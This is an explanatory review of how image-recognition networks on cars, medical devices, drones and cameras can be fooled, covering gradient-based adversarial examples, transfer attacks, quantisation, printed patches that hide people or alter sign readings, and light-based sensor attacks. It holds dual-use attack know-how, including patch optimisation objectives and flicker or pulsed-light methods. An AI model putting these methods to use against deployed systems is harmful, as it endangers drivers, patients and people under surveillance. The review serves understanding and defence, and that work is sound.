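# Security risks of image recognition on edge and IoT devices in healthcare, defence and autonomous vehicles

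## How a device recognises images and where an attacker can interfere

In image recognition, a computer names the things in a picture and usually also locates them. The standard tool is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of stored numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters on labelled pictures until the network's answers match the labels. An edge device runs such a network itself, near the camera, instead of sending images to a data centre. Many edge devices are also Internet of Things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday or industrial equipment with a network connection. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) lists surveillance systems, autonomous vehicles, medical devices and drones among the uses.

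These devices have the usual weaknesses of networked computers, such as weak passwords and forged software updates. Attackers can also exploit their sensors, a weakness that ordinary computers mostly lack. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud Systems* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can change what reaches the sensor without tampering with the device, and that conventional security checks then find nothing wrong. An input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example.

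### From the road sign to the dashboard

Cameras that read traffic signs are a good example because they are common and researchers have often attacked them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use windscreen cameras for this task.

Light from a 25 mph sign passes through the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell sits behind a filter of one colour, so the raw output is a mosaic with a single colour value at each position. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes how an image signal processor turns this mosaic into a normal picture. The processor subtracts the sensor's black level, fills in the missing colours at each position (demosaicing), removes random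 noise, and scales the colour channels so that a grey wall looks grey under any lamp (white balance). A further correction maps the sensor's colours to standard ones, and tone mapping compresses the wide range of outdoor brightness into the narrow range of a display. The result normally has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels, compared with 16,384 levels in a 14-bit raw image.

Engineers designed these steps for human eyes. Li and Li (2026) argue in *FreqAdapt* that this loses information useful to a detector, because demosaicing can blur fine patterns and tone mapping can lose detail in shadows and highlights. Their measurements suggest the loss is modest. On one set of low-light photographs, a detector scored 24.6 out of 100 on conventional pictures, 24.4 on almost unprocessed raw data, and 26.5 with an image processor that retunes itself for each picture. Anything an attacker puts in the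 scene has to pass through all of this processing before it reaches the network.

The network in a sign camera is an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("stop sign") and a confidence score. The software then drops boxes that score below a threshold. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate.

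A camera at 20 frames a second captures a sign dozens of times during an approach, and the next stage combines these detections into one. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but Wang and colleagues found that cars on sale can keep it much longer. They parked four car models in front of a sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still reacted as if the sign were there. They call this spatial memorisation, in which the system stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. The last stage outputs the result. A new speed limit appeared on the dashboard when the car was halfway past the sign, while a stop sign appeared before the car reached it. In most cars a driver then reads the display, and in more automated ones software may act on the result directly.

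A portable medical scanner scans a patient's body, and its network adds a label or outline to the image for a clinician to read. A drone's tracker follows an object from frame to frame, and its output steers the aircraft or goes to an operator's screen.

### Why the network sits in the device, and what that costs

The most obvious reason to process images locally is to avoid delay. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second, so it would travel nearly 7 metres during a half-second wait for a distant server. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) also cite bandwidth and privacy in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 studies, and note that rules in fields such as healthcare typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Connections also fail, and Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*, count use in places with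 poor connectivity among the main advantages of local processing.

Edge and IoT devices have limited memory, processing power and battery life, which restricts the networks they can run. Developers usually address this with quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A network with 25 million parameters takes 100 MB at 32 bits (4 bytes) per parameter, but 25 MB at 8 bits. In a common form of quantisation, the software picks a step size *s* for a group of parameters and replaces each parameter *w* with the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*). The device then calculates with *s* × *q* in place of *w*. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, eight bits allow a step of about 0.008, and no parameter changes by more than about 0.004.

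Small shifts of this kind rarely matter for ordinary pictures, but their effect under attack is less settled. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, that a quantised model inherits the original's weaknesses and that amplified rounding errors add new ones. Cherappa and colleagues, more cautiously, say that accuracy on clean images does not predict resistance to attack, and that pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, can raise or lower that resistance. On both accounts, a maker has to test attacks on the compressed version it ships, because results for the full-size version on a development server may not carry over.

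Edge devices are also easier to reach physically than servers in a guarded data centre. A car may be parked on the street overnight, and a drone can come down in enemy-held territory. Anyone can buy a unit, open it and study it for as long as they like. Fixing a flaw also takes longer, because the maker must update every device in the field, including some that connect only occasionally, whereas the operator of a central service replaces one model. Because the devices are copies of one another, a pattern that works against one car's camera has a good chance of working against every car with the same camera and software.

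Tsiatsikas and colleagues nevertheless describe local processing as a security gain, since it reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the target to the device itself. Local processing does help against an eavesdropper on the network, but it offers little protection against an attacker who has physical possession of the device.

### Four places to interfere

An attacker can interfere with the scene, the camera, the model in the device's memory, or the training data and updates that produce the model. What the attacker needs differs considerably between these targets.

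| Place | What the attacker changes | Knowledge | Access and closeness | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A sign, object or surface in view | Little about the device, if a pattern made for another model also works on this one | No access to the device; one visit to the spot | Little |
| Camera | The light or signals from which the sensor forms an image | How the sensor works | Within range while the device operates | Some special equipment |
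| Stored model | The parameters, or who holds a copy of them | Often hardware or software expertise | A unit in hand, a way in through software, or many queries | The price of a unit, sometimes laboratory tools |
| Training data or update | Example images, their labels, or a new version of the model | How the maker gathers data and releases updates | A foothold in the supply chain; no closeness at all | Little, but patience or an insider |

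The money column is a rough judgement. Wang and colleagues call printed patches low-cost, but the threat table by Cherappa and colleagues lists the stage, knowledge and capability for each family of attack but no prices. The reach of an attack matters as much as its cost. A sticker affects the cars that pass one junction, while Cherappa and colleagues warn that a poisoned model spreads through the whole fleet with the next release.

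Tang and colleagues divide attackers into outsiders, who eavesdrop on or alter data in transit, and insiders, who take part in the system. Curious insiders follow the rules but try to learn other participants' data, while others deliberately feed in false data. Insiders matter most in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, because any one device may belong to the attacker. This division is based on the attacker's relation to the network, so it does not fit two important kinds of attacker well: someone who puts a sticker on a road sign without touching a computer, and a customer who buys a device to take it apart.

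Vassilev and colleagues instead sort attackers by what they control: the training data (with or without its labels), the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use. The weakest attacker can only submit queries and collect answers. Some attacks need control in two places. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so someone must plant it during training and later put the trigger in front of the camera.

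Attackers differ in what they know about the model, as well as in what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internal parameters; Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this information but may still be able to query the model and observe its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, but with a windscreen camera, each query requires another drive past a sign. The practical alternative is transfer, in which the attacker develops the attack on a model they have and relies on it also working against the target.

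Tang and colleagues observe that attacks on centralised services are usually black-box, while attackers at the edge may have partial or full knowledge of the model. They are writing about data theft, but the same applies to deception, since anyone who reads the parameters out of a purchased unit can prepare a white-box attack on every other unit that runs the same model.

Research covers these problems unevenly. Among the studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, roughly a third of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs and a quarter concern theft of intellectual property, chiefly the model. Half of the defence papers address theft, but none addresses adversarial inputs. This gap is specific to research on on-device recognition. Defences exist for larger machines, but it is unclear how many would fit on smaller devices.

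### When an attack counts as a success

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. The attack success rate for either is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. This figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt.

Most papers on traffic signs count each video frame as one attempt. This measures model-level success, which is how often an attack fools the network on single images. System-level success means changing what the whole product finally does, and the two success rates can differ widely. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that fails in every frame during one half of the approach to a sign and succeeds in every frame during the other half. Its success rate averaged over frames is 50%. But in a car with spatial memorisation, which keeps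 a sign once it has been detected, a hiding attack with this pattern never works because the car detects the sign in the half where the attack fails, while an appearing attack always works because one false detection is enough.

More generally, suppose an attack succeeds with probability *x* in each of *m* stretches. The hiding attack must succeed in every stretch, which has probability *x*^*m*, while the appearing attack must succeed in at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. If *x* is 50% and there are five stretches, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

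These formulas treat the stretches as independent. They probably underestimate the success of hiding attacks, because the same sticker in the same light will tend to succeed or fail in neighbouring stretches together. The direction of the effect is still clear, at least for cars that store detections (one of the four did not). In tests of printed white-box attacks on research models, RP2, a sticker method from 2018, succeeded in an average of 57% of frames but scored 6.6% on the corrected measure, largely because it worked in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. SIB, a stronger method from 2019, fell from 87% to 45%.

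### Three grades of evidence

A digital test changes the pixel values in an image file and feeds the file straight to the network, skipping the lens, the sensor and the image processor. It shows that the network has a weakness, but it also gives the attacker exact control over every pixel, which attackers rarely have in the street.

A printed test puts the pattern on paper or a sticker in front of a real camera. Vassilev and colleagues note that physical attacks must also work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and within the limits of the camera. Most printed tests still stop at the output of a research model and don't include tracking or display.

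Testing a commercial product covers the whole recognition chain, including the parts the maker keeps secret, but such tests are rare. Wang and colleagues found that, of six earlier studies with working printed attacks on traffic signs, four had tried no commercial vehicle and two had tried one vehicle model each. They built three of these attacks on two research models each and tried them on every combination of car and sign that their four test cars supported. Two of the 30 set-ups worked, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models.

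An attack's published transfer rate did not predict how well it would work on the cars. FTE, a 2022 method with a published rate of 89.8%, fooled none of them, while RP2, with a rate of 18.9%, hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs.

The tests on products also have limits. They took place at 5 mph on an empty car-park roof in sunshine, with three runs per set-up. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about once in twenty. A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence that the car would withstand an attacker who had first extracted its model.

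Documented malicious attacks differ from those made in laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, an online identity service that counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020 by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. They also cite a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, where researchers examined 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring the picture, without computing the changes.

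## How a changed image or printed pattern misleads a model

Unlike the fraudsters who got past the web-page detector, researchers usually calculate how to change a picture, using the same mathematics developers use to train the network. The calculation explains how a change too faint to see can alter the network's answer, and why an attacker who must print the change needs a different approach.

### The attacker's problem

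A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Developers train a network by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss function *L*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the list of numbers and *y* is the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the picture to increase the loss.

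There has to be some limit on the adjustment, because anyone can fool a network by swapping the whole picture for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in a form that has become standard:

maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) over all changes *d* in which no entry is larger than *e* in either direction.

A limit of *e* = 8/255 means each colour value can change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer.

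The limit *e* is a rough substitute for "a person would not notice", and researchers also use other limits. In the one-pixel attack, reviewed in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may change one pixel by any amount but no others. A sticker resembles that attack more than it resembles a faint change across the whole image, because it changes a small area a great deal.

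### One step along the gradient

Even if every value could only move up or down by exactly *e*, there would be 2^150,528 combinations to try. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, avoided the search by using the gradient, a list that gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Developers already compute such slopes for the parameters during training, and the same procedure (backpropagation) gives the slopes for the picture at little extra cost. The attack is then a single line:

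*d* = *e* × sign(gradient of *L* with respect to *x*).

The attacker raises each value with a positive slope by *e* and lowers each value with a negative slope by *e*. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attacker then clips any value outside the permitted range to keep the picture valid.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by moving each pixel value about one brightness step. On small pictures of handwritten digits they allowed a much larger change, a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier then mislabelled 99.9% of the pictures. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers, so checking for low confidence scores would not have revealed the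 attack.

### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose there are 150,528 input values, every weight is either 0.001 or -0.001, and the attacker may change each value by 2/255, or about 0.0078.

If the attacker moves each value in the direction that its weight favours, all the contributions have the same sign:

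150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by chance. Most contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003.

The aligned change therefore shifts the score about 388 times as much as the noise does, although both change every point in the original picture by the same amount. If the score feeds a standard two-class model that gave the right answer a 70% probability, the aligned change lowers this to about 42% and reverses the decision. The noise lowers it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

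These numbers assume weights of a fixed size. Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so a larger picture isn't automatically an easier target. Still, the same pattern appears in real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and the aligned change raised that rate to 99%. They also trained networks on pictures with random noise added, but those networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. For the same reason, a camera can work well in rain or with grainy images and still fail against a calculated change. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) also notes that networks tolerate large amounts of ordinary noise, but that adversarial changes don't lie in random directions.

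Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that developers choose nearly linear building blocks because these are easy to train, and that this near-linearity also makes the networks easy to attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper found that the line from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of them, whereas the linear explanation assumes it stays within one. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. It weakens the arithmetic above less, because small contributions can still add up across many pieces if the slopes mostly keep their signs.

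### Repeating the step

If the slopes change as the picture changes, a single large step will overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of about 63% to 69% for the one-step method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with limits between 2 and 32 brightness levels. Raising the limit sixteenfold therefore increased the error rate by at most about six percentage points.

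Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. With a step size *a*, the rule is:

*x*(next) = P(*x*(now) + *a* × sign(gradient of *L* at *x*(now))).

P stands for projection. If a step takes any value more than *e* from the original picture, the projection moves it back to the limit. The attacker normally starts from a random point within the limit and may repeat the procedure from several starting points.

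Projected gradient descent (PGD) could get stuck at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five pictures per data set. The end points differed, but their losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test. Their experiments don't rule out rare pictures with much higher losses that gradients fail to find.

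A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked pictures to make it resist them, and it labelled 87.3% of untouched small photographs correctly. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A manufacturer that tests only the one-step attack will therefore overestimate how well its model resists stronger ones.

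### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Both methods need the gradient, which an attacker can calculate only with the model's parameters. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) describes what attackers do without them. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can make small changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then reduce the alteration step by step while the label stays wrong. Both approaches take many queries. An attacker who cannot query the target has to rely on transfer.

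In a transfer attack, the attacker collects pictures similar to those the target was built for and trains a stand-in model on them. Because the attacker knows everything about the stand-in, they can run PGD on it and then show the resulting pictures to the real target.

An adversarial image made for one model can fool another, even though the two have different parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an adversarial change works if it points in broadly the right direction and is large enough. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so their harmful directions overlap. To test this, they made adversarial images of digits using a deep network and gave them to two much simpler classifiers. When the deep network and a linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a very different type of classifier, which responds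 only near patterns it has learned. This suggests that shared linear behaviour accounts for much of the transfer between models, but not all of it.

The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on how closely the stand-in resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues used two stand-ins to attack their resistant network, which had kept 50.0% accuracy under seven direct steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the stand-in was a separately trained copy that had gone through the same protective training. It was 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary pictures, so that attack had almost no effect. An attacker who knows the network's design but not how the maker trained it may therefore fail. This may be one reason so few of the transferred sign attacks worked on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

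Attackers can improve the stand-in by training it on the target's labels. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) studied this for networks small enough to run on microcontrollers, the cheap chips in doorbells and parking sensors. The paper assumed that an attacker has temporary access to the device, feeds it 50,000 pictures and records only the label it gives each one. A stand-in trained on these labels gave the same label as the target for about 83% of pictures. The researchers then ran PGD on the stand-in with a limit of 8/255 and fed the altered pictures to the target.

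On a test with ten kinds of object, the attack cut the 8-bit target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and the full-precision (32-bit) version's from 84.8% to 40.2%. It had much less effect when the task was to say whether a picture contained a person. Accuracy then fell from 86.1% to 75.7% for the 8-bit model and from 86.5% to 74.4% for the full-precision one. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-way choice leaves fewer wrong answers close to the right one. The attacker had an advantage, because the 50,000 pictures came from the collection used to train the target. Still, the copied model was good enough to mislead the target, and the compressed version withstood the attack no better than the original.

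### Whether quantisation protects a model

Several earlier studies had found that quantised models were harder to attack. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, ran ten attacks on three small networks and reported that 8-bit versions generally resisted the attacks better than 16-bit versions, which resisted them better than full-precision ones. Adversarial examples built on the full-precision models also transferred poorly to the quantised ones.

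Rounding could produce this result in two ways. It might erase the attacker's change, as rounding to whole pounds erases a few pence. That would be real protection, at least against small changes. Or it might only disrupt the attacker's calculation. A quantised network's output changes in steps as its input changes. The slope is zero on each step and undefined at each edge, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls this gradient masking. The harmful image still exists, but attacks that need gradients fail to find it.

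Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Costa and Pinto's results for the ten-object test, as Huckelberry and colleagues report them, look very different when sorted by what each attack uses. The last row adds the copied-model attack.

| Attack | What it learns from the target | Accuracy left, 8-bit model | Accuracy left, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Confidence scores | 87.5% | 24.7% |
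| Square (limit per pixel) | Confidence scores | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary | Labels only | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| GeoDA | Labels only | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| PGD on a copied model | Labels only | 38.0% | 40.2% |

Before the attack, accuracy was 87.5% and 88.3% in the first four rows and 85.3% and 84.8% in the last. The 8-bit model looks almost immune to attacks that rely on small changes in its confidence scores, probably because an 8-bit score often stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Pictures that fool the model still exist, however, because it does about as badly as the full-precision model against attacks that use only the label. The sizes of the changes to the pictures differ between rows, so results can be compared across each row, but the table cannot rank the attacks.

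The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues did nearly equal damage to the quantised and full-precision versions, so their figures don't support their further conclusion that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Rival attacks that use only labels also did nearly equal damage to both versions. Only the rivals that use confidence scores worked far better at full precision.

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) showed the masking in the extreme case of networks with one-bit parameters. Ordinary PGD reduced a full-precision network to 0% accuracy but left its binary counterpart at 27%, because the binary network was overconfident. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 20 and the only other class a score of 0. The probability of the right class is then so close to 1 that a computer working with 32-bit numbers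 rounds it to exactly 1. The error is zero, and so is every slope that depends on it. Dividing both scores by ten gives 2 and 0, for which the probability is 88%, and the slopes are no longer zero. The network's answer stays the same because the right class still has the higher score. With a suitable scaling factor, Gupta and Ajanthan reduced the same binary network's accuracy to 0%.

Comparing attacks can also reveal gradient masking. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of a model, can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, its gradients must be masked. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports a 2-bit network that kept 71% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 62% under a black-box one. A second 2-bit network, with a different function between its layers, showed neither masking nor any gain in resistance. *Impact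 of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traced the masking to the rounding of activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. Rounding only the parameters gave no apparent resistance.

Costa and Pinto, however, conclude that quantisation moves pictures further from the point where the model's answer changes. In their tests, the boundary attack needed a change of about 0.08 of the brightness range on the 8-bit model and only 0.01 at full precision. But an attack can show only that a misleading picture exists at a certain distance, not that none is closer. The copied-model attack worked against a model of the same design on many pictures, with changes limited to about 0.03.

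Some attacks probably do transfer poorly, as Costa and Pinto saw. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) describes two causes. Rounding shifts the network's internal values, and the slopes of the stand-in and the target no longer match. An attacker can deal with both by building quantisation into the stand-in, and the study found that examples made this way transfer better.

The mismatch between an 8-bit network and its full-precision version can be tiny. *AERIAL* (2026) measured it on networks that read brain signals. Direct attacks left an 8-bit network with about 22.6% accuracy, and attacks built on the full-precision version left it with about 22.8%. The slopes of the two versions pointed in almost exactly the same direction. These results support the findings on images but don't replace them, because brain signals are a different kind of data.

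A manufacturer therefore shouldn't count 8-bit quantisation as a defence. It may even make a model less reliable under ordinary conditions. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that compressing a network after training can make it worse at handling degraded or unfamiliar images while its accuracy on clean ones stays high.

### From faint changes to a visible patch

A change of two brightness steps is hard to preserve when a camera photographs it. Printer ink, uneven light and sensor noise each alter how a surface appears by more than that, and the camera's processing alters it further. The attacker also cannot repaint everything the camera sees. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be faint. Its attacker may change only one small area but can put anything there.

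They also wanted a pattern that would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. To make one, they pasted the patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average probability of a chosen label:

maximise the average of log P(chosen label | photograph with patch) over photographs, positions, sizes and angles.

A printed patch can distract a classifier across many different scenes. In a well-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. Placing a printed sticker beside the fruit changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view. This kind of classifier gives one label to the whole image, and the patch supplied stronger evidence for "toaster" than the fruit did for "banana".

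Strong, high-contrast patterns also survive quantisation better than faint ones. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) compared a full-precision network with one trained with simulated rounding. PGD with a limit of 0.03 cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 79.3% to 3.2%, but the other network's only from 74.9% to 52.6%. PGD needs gradients, so gradient masking may explain part of that gap. By contrast, a patch of 8 by 8 pixels succeeded 88% of the time against the full-precision network and 82% against the other.

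The advantage varies with the patch and the network. Guesmi and colleagues report success above 70% even at 2 bits for one patch method on very small pictures. On ImageNet photographs, however, that method's success rate fell from 99% at full precision to 56% at 2 bits in one network. Another method's success rate on small pictures fell from 96% to 42% when the researchers converted one network to 8 bits. They pasted their patches into image files, so these figures don't include the losses from printing and photographing.

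### Making a pattern survive the real world

The view of a printed object changes with every step the observer takes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) with a method they called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the chosen label's probability for one picture, the attacker maximises its average over a whole range of viewing conditions:

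maximise the average over *t* of log P(chosen label | *t*(*x* + *d*)).

Here *t* is a randomly drawn condition, such as a rotation, a change of distance, a different brightness or added noise. At each step the attacker simulates a batch of conditions, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern. Averaging cancels out features that help the attack from one angle but hurt it from others, and strengthens those that help from most angles.

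Athalye and colleagues applied the method to the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled a similarly treated baseball an espresso in 59%. These results ended a debate about whether adversarial examples would stop working when the camera moved. However, the method prepares a pattern only for the conditions included in the simulation. A pattern that has to work under very different conditions is a compromise between them.

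A printed pattern is also limited to the colours a printer can produce. A screen can show saturated colours that ink on paper cannot reproduce, and a printer replaces them with the nearest colours it has. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), using a calculation that penalised colours far from those their printer could produce. Attackers commonly also penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera blurs fine detail and a smooth pattern loses less detail.

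Distance sets a harder limit, as a rough calculation shows. A camera with a 90-degree view and 1,920 pixels across sees a strip 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so a patch 40 centimetres wide covers about 38 pixels. At 40 metres it covers about 10. Many detectors first shrink the frame, for example to 640 pixels across, which leaves about 13 pixels at 10 metres and only 3 at 40 metres, too few to show a fine pattern. Movement blurs the pattern further. Someone walking across the view at 1.5 metres a second moves 3 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, which smears the pattern over about three pixels of the full frame at 10 metres.

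### An early patch against a person detector

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé combined these techniques in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). People are a harder target than stop signs, which all look alike, because people vary in clothing, build and posture. The researchers made a white-box attack on YOLOv2, a one-stage object detector whose parameters they had. They pasted a patch onto the people in a set of photographs, randomly varied its size, angle, brightness and contrast, and minimised a weighted sum of three terms: a penalty for unprintable colours, a penalty for rough texture, and the detector's estimate that a box contains any object.

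The last term mattered most. On test photographs with the patch pasted in, the detector found only about 26% of the people it had found without the patch. It found about 78% with a version that lowered the score for the class "person" instead, and 87% with a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

The researchers also printed the patch on a piece of cardboard about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. It often hid them from the detector, but they had to hold it in the right position in front of the body, because the researchers had always placed it there when computing the pattern. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector with a very different design.

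Later researchers moved the pattern onto clothing, which folds as the wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues included the way cloth deforms in their simulation. Their printed shirt had a success rate of 57% against YOLOv2, compared with 74% for the digital version and 18% for an earlier method that treated the pattern as a flat sheet. Most of the improvement came from simulating the physical world better. YOLOv2 still detected the wearer in a large share of the tests, so a surveillance system that needs only one detection would still have raised an alarm.

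## Attacks on how a camera forms an image and judges distance

Patches and printed shirts change the object in front of the camera, but an attacker can also leave the object alone and interfere with how the camera records it. *GhostImage* (2020) distinguishes these attacks on the camera's perception from attacks that alter a sign or a road surface. Under such an attack, the network may work as designed and still give a wrong answer, because the image it receives no longer matches the scene.

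### Exposure and row-by-row readout

During an exposure, each cell of the sensor collects light, and its reading rises with the brightness of the scene and the length of the exposure. Once a cell is full, its reading stops rising and the detail there is lost, so the camera adjusts the exposure time automatically. An attacker can point a bright lamp or laser at the lens to fill the cells under the glare. The camera responds with a shorter exposure, which darkens the rest of the image.

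Dazzling a camera is a crude attack, and it is hard to carry out on a moving vehicle. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues explain in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) that it disables the whole vision system and requires the attacker to keep the beam on the camera as the vehicle moves. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues also note in *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) that earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

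Many cheap sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to work through 1,000 rows, each row starts 0.02 milliseconds after the one above it. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can be bright during some rows and dim during others. The camera then records stripes across an object that looks evenly lit to people.

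In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) calculated how a light should flicker so that the resulting stripes in an image would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. This worked in up to 84% of attempts in simulations and experiments with LED lamps. Daylight should weaken the effect, since the sun adds the same steady light to every row and reduces the contrast between the stripes. A sensor with a global shutter exposes all its rows at once, so it records no stripes, although the brightness of the whole frame may still vary.

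### Pulsed light against cameras that merge exposures

A single exposure often cannot capture both a bright sky and a dark underpass. Many cameras therefore use temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several pictures taken in quick succession with different exposure times. The short exposure keeps the detail in the sky, and the long one keeps the detail in the shadows. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) cites sensor designs in which the longest exposure lasts from about 60 to 1,000 times as long as the shortest.

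Merging exposures works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. Suppose a grey wall gives a reading of 2 in an exposure lasting one unit of time, and 100 in an exposure lasting 50 units. Both imply a brightness of 2 per unit, so the software can combine them. If pulses of light add 150 to the long exposure but miss the short one, the long exposure implies a brightness of 5 per unit. The software then has to reconcile the two measurements, using rules that manufacturers keep secret. The merged image may be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

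Domeke and colleagues aimed a pulsed light at seven cameras from 2 metres away in a dimly lit room. They compared each camera's recording with three others it made without the lamp, under steady light and under irregular flashing. They counted a frame as extremely darkened if it was at least 80% darker than the comparison recording. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames met this threshold compared with steady light, and a quarter did compared with irregular flashing. The phone's typical frame became brighter, though, so its video switched between glare and near-darkness. On a Wyze home security camera, about a third of the frames met the threshold in both comparisons.

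These percentages make the attack look stronger than it was, because the steady lamp had brightened the comparison recordings. In one test on the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 without the lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. Even the unlit scene would count as extremely dark compared with steady light, and the pulses darkened it by about a fifth. The camera's behaviour is stronger evidence that the attack worked. It switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility, in all ten trials with the pulses and in none with steady light or irregular flashing.

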